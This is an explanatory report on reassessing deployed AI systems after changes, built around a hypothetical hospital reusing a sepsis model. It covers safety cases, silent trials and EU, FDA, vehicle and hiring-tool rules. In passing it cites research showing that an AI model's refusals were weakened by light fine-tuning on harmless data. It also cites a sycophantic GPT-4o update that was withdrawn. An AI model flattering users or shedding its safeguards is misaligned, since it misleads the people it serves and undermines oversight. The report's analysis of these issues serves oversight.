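Oak can bring its evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* explains that, unlike checking compliance with a technical standard, making a safety case requires people to show that they have understood the relevant risks and dealt with them sufficiently. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds that the approach relies on the system working in conditions similar to those its designers considered.

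Oak's main claim might be that the model is safe and fair enough to help nurses find sepsis on its adult wards. The claim depends on three assumptions:

| Assumption | Indicator | Reassessment trigger | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood results reach the model within two hours | Daily share of results that take longer | Above 5% for two days running | Hide the risk scores and have nurses screen patients with a checklist |
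| The model detects at least 80% of cases in both men and women | Sensitivity for each sex, from a monthly review of records | A CUSUM alarm for either sex | Have nurses screen everyone of that sex with the checklist |
| A nurse responds to each alert within 30 minutes | Share of alerts answered in time on each shift | Below 90% on three shifts in a week | Send alerts to a hospital-wide emergency team |

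A reassessment trigger is a change or measurement that a team has agreed will require a new assessment. Agreeing on it beforehand makes it harder for a busy manager to explain away a bad result. The fallback also has to work in the situation that sets off the trigger. For example, if nurses are too busy to answer alerts, Oak can't solve the problem by asking them to screen more patients by hand.

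Few patients at Oak develop sepsis in any one month, so a problem will be slow to show up in the sensitivity figures. If late blood results are making the model miss more cases, the first indicator could show the cause within two days.

### Updating a safety case from operating data

Engineers call such measurements safety performance indicators. Each tests a claim in the safety case, so a bad result shows which part of the argument is in doubt. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that should stay at least a metre from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty or faulty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case may be wrong.

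A long record without failures can also strengthen a safety case, but less than people might expect. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a system that has run for n hours without failing has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without a failure, if nothing else is known about it. If engineers already have good reason to be 95% confident that it contains no faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without a failure.

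Both calculations assume the future will resemble the past. If Elm has used its model for 10,000 hours without a dangerous failure, Oak can't simply rely on that record, because its patients and staff are different. Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that anyone can reach such confidence about a machine-learning model, because nobody understands its workings well enough. They recommend surrounding it with simpler safeguards that engineers can test in the usual way. At Oak, one safeguard could be a short program that hides any risk score based on blood results more than two hours old. It contains no machine learning, so most of Elm's evidence that it works would still apply.

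*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests comparing each new version with the one before it and recording which version each piece of evidence comes from. But comparing only successive versions can hide a slow decline. If each of ten updates lowers sensitivity by one percentage point, every comparison may look acceptable while sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. So Oak should also compare each version with the one it first approved.

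### Silent trials, staged release and rollback

Engineers can also limit the harm from a change by introducing it gradually.

| Practice | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Regression tests:** run old test cases on the new version | Negative flips (new mistakes) | Situations that the test cases leave out |
| **Silent trial:** run the model on live data without showing staff the results | Faults in the data and differences between patients | How staff respond to the model |
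| **Staged release:** start with one ward, then add others | Confusion or extra work for staff, while few patients are at risk | Rare harms, and problems that appear only at full scale |
| **Rollback:** return to the previous version | Nothing by itself, but it limits harm from known faults | Faults nobody has noticed, and changes outside the software |

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which had a blockage that would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on images held back from the training data. The researchers then ran a silent trial from August to December 2020, testing the model on new patients while doctors continued their usual care without seeing the predictions. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney as blocked.

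The researchers first suspected the patients, who were younger than before and had more blocked kidneys on the right side. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. After retraining on both sets of patients, the model reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.92 on another 711 kidneys.

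Kwong and colleagues also reported that the model's sensitivity was above 90% in every group they checked. But only six of the blocked kidneys in the last trial belonged to girls. The model detected all six, which even a model with a true sensitivity of 70% would do about 12% of the time.

Many silent trials measure only part of what a hospital needs to know. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was actually wrong with the hospital's patients. The reviewers also found relatively little information on how staff would use the tools, and no formal guidelines for running such trials.

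At Oak, a silent trial could show how many alerts the model would send each night, but not whether nurses would answer them in time. The hospital could find out by releasing the model on one ward first. But if that ward has 200 patients a month and the model seriously harms one patient in 1,000, the hospital has only an 18% chance of seeing any such harm in the first month. A single ward also can't show whether the hospital-wide emergency team could handle alerts from every ward at once, just as smaller outages, in which Waymo's confirmation requests had worked, couldn't show whether they would work in a larger one.

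Oak has no earlier version of the model to return to, so rolling back would mean screening by hand. Nurses would need to keep practising this, especially if people lose skills when they rely on AI, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests.

Engineers have to collect some evidence before a change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore recommends working out early what evidence they will need. For example, once nurses start seeing the alerts, Oak can no longer measure how quickly they would have found sepsis without the alerts.

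### What practitioners do

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine-learning systems. Four of the companies had formal ethics reviews, but these were sometimes optional. Interviewees said there was no rigorous way to find these risks after launch unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them.

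The researchers explained FMEA and STPA to interviewees for about five minutes each, then discussed each method with them for ten minutes. Interviewees thought that both would bring useful structure to their work. They found FMEA more familiar but worried that it could overlook how people interact with a system. Several also doubted that they could put a number on the likelihood of a social harm, as FMEA requires. Interviewees liked that STPA begins with the people a system might harm, but expected it to need more training and more cooperation between teams.

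They saw company incentives as a major obstacle. Product teams earn credit for launching features, so they may resist a review that causes delay, and the people who find a problem may have no authority to fix it. One product manager said that engineering teams would do this work themselves only if their incentives changed dramatically.

These were first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, mostly at large multinational companies. The interviews show what might keep companies from using these methods, but not whether the methods would make their products safer.

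Later researchers tried STPA on AI systems. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) applied it to scores that many American states use to flag patients who may misuse prescription drugs. Officials introduced the scores to reduce addiction and overdoses, but the scores targeted drug diversion, meaning the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. The team concluded that reducing diversion could increase deaths. Testing a model's accuracy would not reveal this problem, because even a model that predicted diversion perfectly could have it. The analysis took seven people, including an STPA expert and a sociologist, and they relied on public documents because they had no access to a real scoring system.

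Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, used STPA to study a sepsis alert for premature babies, an automatic insulin-dosing system and image generators. They found that STPA's four steps needed only small adaptations for AI. A recurring problem was that model builders had no way to send feedback to the people who had collected the data. *From Silos to Systems* suggests that teams can use STPA's diagrams to track changes over time. It also warns that the method takes time and expertise, and that a poor analysis can give false reassurance. Neither set of case studies measured whether STPA prevented more harm than another method.

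Little recent evidence shows how widely organisations reassess AI systems. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes studies that link monitoring to certification, so that a change in conditions can prompt a new safety evaluation. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice. Automatic reassessment is also at an early stage. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, found little direct evidence that it works for continuously updated systems.

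### The cost of reassessment

The main objection to frequent reassessment is that it costs too much and delays improvements. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military software, says a system can't keep up with weekly updates if every patch requires certification from scratch. Delay can also cause harm when the update fixes a dangerous fault.

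Suppose a fault in Oak's model harms four patients a month, and a fix is ready. A full reassessment would take three months, during which the fault would harm 12 more patients. If one fix in ten introduces a new fault that harms 40 patients before anyone notices, releasing the fix immediately would harm an average of four. The full reassessment would therefore do more harm than it prevents. About one more patient would be harmed during a one-week check, so the check would be worthwhile if it caught more than about a quarter of the new faults. The answer would change if a new fault could harm hundreds of patients, or if Oak could switch the model off and screen by hand just as safely while engineers checked the fix.

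Engineers can reduce the work of reassessment by building the safety case in modules. *The missing link* (2021) proposes this for the software that self-driving cars use to recognise their surroundings, since developers may retrain it often. Most of the claims in the safety case depend on the task rather than on a particular model, so after retraining, engineers need to recheck only the model's measured error rates. Software can then recalculate the claims that depend on those rates.

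This works only if the effects of an update stay within its module. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that an update may need only a local check if it keeps to its interface contract, whereas a change to the interface may invalidate several claims. But an update that keeps to its contract can still cause problems outside its module. If a new version of Oak's model produces scores in the same format but sends twice as many alerts, nurses may no longer be able to answer them in time.

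Oak could also approve some changes in advance. For example, it might let engineers recalibrate the model every month without a new review, provided that no patient's estimated risk shifts by more than two percentage points and the model still passes its tests for both men and women. It would also need to limit the total shift, because 12 monthly changes of two points could add up to 24 points. The certification of the 737 MAX similarly gave too little attention to how individual changes added up.

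A third approach is to match the effort to the risk. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends targeted regression tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation for major ones, such as giving a robot more physical power. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes ranking the claims that a change puts in doubt by how much safety depends on them and how much new evidence would cost. But someone has to judge whether a change is minor before seeing its effects, and OpenAI misjudged this for its April 2025 update.

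No trials seem to show which of these practices prevents the most harm. Researchers could randomly assign hospitals to different ways of reassessing the same update, but *AI as an intervention* notes that randomised trials of medical AI are expensive. Serious harm is also uncommon, so a trial would need many patients. If one practice led to harm in 1% of patients and another in 0.8%, researchers would need about 35,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if they assigned whole hospitals, because patients in the same hospital share staff and equipment.

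## What do laws and company policies require when a system changes?

Oak Hospital could decide what to recheck before using Elm's sepsis model, but sometimes a law or a company's own policy specifies this. The main rules differ on which changes are large enough to require a new assessment.

| Rule | What requires a new assessment | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Requirements start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
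| US medical devices | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the regulator approved it in advance | In force |
| US vehicles | Nothing before an update, but a safety defect requires a recall | In force |
| New York City hiring tools | A year has passed since the last audit | In force |
| AI developers' safety policies | Usually a large gain in capability, or a major change in how people can use the model | Mostly voluntary |

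### Substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act (2024), the European Union's main law on AI, places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices. Before selling one, the provider (usually its developer) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, even if the same customer keeps using the modified system.

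According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European think tank CERRE, a change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 128*, more broadly includes any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. The difference matters because a provider often can't tell whether an update affects compliance until it has done much of the assessment.

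Under the EU AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn while in use are not substantial if the provider planned and assessed them at the start. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be.

CERRE gives the example of a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, adds attendance records and has it analyse videos, the change is probably substantial. It is less clear whether the change is substantial if the retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications or lowers the cut-off on a settings page. Lowering the cut-off can create a fairness gap even though the code and training data stay the same. For example, if a cut-off of 80 passes 20% of each of two groups and a cut-off of 70 passes 40% of one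 and 28% of the other, lowering it from 80 to 70 creates a gap of 12 percentage points.

A new conformity assessment may take less work than the first. CERRE notes that the EU's general guide to product rules lets companies reuse tests of anything the modification did not affect. For hiring tools, the provider does the assessment itself, which is cheaper but less independent than using an outside body.

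A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must help by sharing documentation and known weaknesses and giving access for testing, unless it has clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. However, CERRE finds no direct duty on the customer to tell the original provider about the modification.

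### What the 2026 amendments postponed

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because technical standards were late. The requirements will now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

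Other parts of the Act already apply. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the first bans on particular uses began to apply in February 2025, the rules on general-purpose models in August 2025 and most of the rest in August 2026. The article on repeating a conformity assessment has not been postponed, but the requirements a provider would check in that assessment have, so the article has little practical effect for now.

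The same is true of monitoring after sale. The Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data throughout a system's life and, where relevant, analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The amendments removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan and instead require it to publish guidance and a voluntary template by September 2, 2027.

A high-risk system that a provider puts on the market before the new start date is exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly. The provider can also sell new copies of the same model under this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

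A vendor that first sells a hiring tool to private companies in November 2027 could still be selling it in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements, even if the applicants and jobs are very different by then. The vendor would also have a reason to avoid redesigning the tool, even to make it fairer.

### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission set the threshold high so that most fine-tuning would not subject a company to the full duties of a provider.

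The computing power used to modify a model is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how much safety the model loses. Cao and colleagues weakened Llama 3.1 8B's refusals by fine-tuning it on 1,600 harmless examples. Even if each example were 1,000 words long, they would total about two million tokens (words or parts of words), while Meta trained the original model on about 15 trillion. The fine-tuning therefore needed less than a millionth of the computing power used for the original training.

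A company that turns a general-purpose system into a hiring tool will become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it uses too little computing power to reach the threshold. But a company that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions would usually fall below the threshold and outside the high-risk list, so neither rule would require it to repeat the developer's safety tests.

### Change control plans for medical devices

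In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For AI, the agency can also approve future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) sets out the agency's current advice. The plan has three parts, shown here with invented entries for a sepsis model.

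| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes the maker may make | Retrain the model once a year on new patients |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will develop, test and release them | Release only if sensitivity is at least 80% for both men and women |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks, and how the maker will control them | More alerts could overload nurses, so limit the number per shift |

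The manufacturer can then make these changes without another submission. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan does not give blanket permission for a device to learn by itself, serve a new purpose or use any replacement model.

Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, was updated under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the maker had to test the retrained model on patients whose data it had not used in training. The model had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears), and its performance for subgroups could not fall below the previous version's by more than an agreed margin.

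The fixed targets protect against a slow decline in overall performance. The subgroup check gives weaker protection because it compares each version only with the previous one, so small losses for one group could add up.

Few AI-enabled medical devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%), from a different sample.

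An FDA official confirmed that plans are optional, according to RAPS's *Experts*, a report from an industry conference. Dabek and colleagues call the low numbers a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. Some makers may not intend to change their models. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI, explains that makers generally lock a model once it is authorised, so it doesn't learn from new patients.

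It is hard to tell how often makers retrain their models or tell anyone about it. In Dabek and colleagues' study, 74% of the plans described how the maker would notify users of a change. Makers planned to use the label or instructions for 70% of the devices with a notification plan, a notice in the software for 33% and a direct message for 30%, with some using several methods. A doctor who doesn't reread the label or instructions could easily miss a notice there. These figures describe what makers planned to do, not how often users heard about updates.

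According to *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, makers give the FDA detailed information about planned changes, but the public summaries include only some of it for legal and confidentiality reasons. A plan that appears to lack a test protocol may therefore have one that the public can't read.

A model's performance can also decline when nobody has changed the model. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline, because it is not a reportable event. Each extra case the model misses may look like an ordinary error, so no single report would reveal the trend.

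### Recalls of vehicle software

American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, does not approve a vehicle before sale or a software update before release. If a company finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, it must notify the agency and fix the defect free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall.

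Evidence of danger triggers a recall, whatever the size of the change. A defect in a two-line edit counts as much as one in a complete redesign, so nobody has to predict which updates are minor. Companies can also release urgent repairs without waiting for permission.

The drawback is that the public encounters the fault before the company files a recall. In the school-bus case, Waymo filed its recall 11 weeks after the first known event, when every car already had the fix. The recall still created a public record of the cause and gave the regulator a stated remedy to check later incidents against. But recalls depend on someone noticing a pattern, which is harder when a fault is rare or affects few people.

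Some other rules require approval before a change. California's utilities commission had to approve Waymo's larger service area, so the change of place led to a review even if the software stayed the same. Under UN Regulation 156, which the EU applies, a carmaker must check whether each software update affects the vehicle's existing approval and, if so, go back to the approval authority before releasing the update.

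### Yearly audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. This time limit applies whether or not the tool has changed. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates about the tool.

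For a tool that selects or rejects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, women's ratio is 0.75. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity and for combinations of the two, but may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

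A yearly audit can reveal a gap that came from new applicants, even if the vendor has not changed the software. But a vendor can update the tool the day after an audit without triggering another. Results from one employer may also not apply to the next, yet an employer that has never used the tool is allowed to rely on an audit of other employers' data. The rule therefore permits the portability trap. And because the audit measures only selection rates, it can miss a tool that has become worse at recognising good candidates from one group.

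Compliance seems to be low, though researchers can't tell how low. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, or may not have used a tool it covers. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

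Enforcement has relied heavily on complaints, which candidates are unlikely to make about a tool they don't know exists. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

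Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required companies that use high-risk systems to assess the systems' impact every year, and again within 90 days of a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. Companies also had to review each system for discrimination every year, whether or not it had changed. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 amid pressure to rewrite it. The 2024 text is a useful model for combining yearly checks with checks after a change, but it may not reflect what companies in Colorado must do now.

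### When AI developers test again

The largest AI developers have policies for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Gains in capability are the main trigger for this testing. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. It defined this as either a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods, or six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. The company has since revised the policy.

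OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 also covers changes in how people can use a model. Letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights can require a new assessment if the old one no longer reasonably applies. But the framework focuses on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Tests for these risks are not designed to find sycophancy like that in the GPT-4o update OpenAI withdrew that April.

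Some rules now back these promises. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* for general-purpose models goes further. Developers who sign it agree to update their risk report for models that pose the most serious risks if the case for accepting those risks no longer holds. This could happen because of new training or a material change in how people use the model or what they connect it to.

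Developers have also begun to give outside evaluators access for longer periods. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

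Evaluators already inside a company can examine a change without first showing that it is large enough, and they may notice small changes that add up. Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal powers over a bank, while these evaluators depend on agreements with the companies they assess. The evaluators are also better placed to study a developer's models than to find out what happens when a hospital connects one to its records.

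### Changes that the provider did not make

Most of these rules leave out changes of setting, such as Oak's plan to use Elm's sepsis model. The software and its purpose would stay the same. Unless the model's approval excluded hospitals like Oak, the move would probably not count as a substantial modification in the EU or need a new submission to the FDA, even though the patients, the laboratory and the number of nurses are all different.

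Connected systems create a similar problem. CERRE describes a hospital with several AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and system C uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alert afterwards. A's vendor releases a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification, and nobody has changed C. Suppose that A used to place 100 of 200 elderly patients in the high-risk class and now places 60 there. C will apply its looser alert limits to the 40 patients no longer in that class, although its vendor tested those limits on patients classed as low-risk by the old version of A. C may then miss some of the 40 who get worse.

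A few provisions of the AI Act could help. Monitoring after sale should cover interactions between AI systems, so C's vendor might discover the problem. Public bodies and some companies will also have to assess how a listed high-risk system affects people's rights before they first use it, and update that information if, for example, the people affected change. This would apply to a system like Amsterdam's welfare model. But they will only have to update the information, not test the model again, and the duty does not start until December 2027.

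### Should the triggers be stricter?

CERRE argues against treating too many updates as substantial, because companies might avoid the paperwork by not improving their systems. Its series receives support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from lighter rules. The concern is still reasonable, because in the earlier example of a dangerous fault in Oak's model, a three-month reassessment did more harm than releasing the fix at once.

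The case for stricter triggers is that small changes can do serious damage and providers are poor judges of which ones will, as with OpenAI's April 2025 update. Changes can also add up, as they did on the 737 MAX. CERRE itself suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial one, but warns that this would also add to the cost.

Much of the disagreement over triggers is about the size of the assessment that follows. Regulators have good reason to keep triggers rare if each one leads to a full review, but they could set many more if a minor update required only a day of tests on the affected claims. The EU's product guide already allows this kind of partial retesting.

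Requiring providers to reassess more of their own updates would still not help Oak or the patients whom system C misses. For those cases, a better trigger for reassessment is a measured result, such as a sharp rise in alerts or a fall in sensitivity for one group, because it applies no matter who caused the rise or fall. Small hospitals see too few cases to detect a fall in sensitivity quickly, so they could watch faster signals, such as late blood results, and repeat a short assessment each year.

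Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the result. Oak would be the first to know that its laboratory had slowed down, but it may not have the data or expertise to retest the model. The vendor has both but may never hear about the slowdown. Requiring hospitals to report such changes, and vendors to say which ones matter, would cost much less than a new conformity assessment for every hospital.
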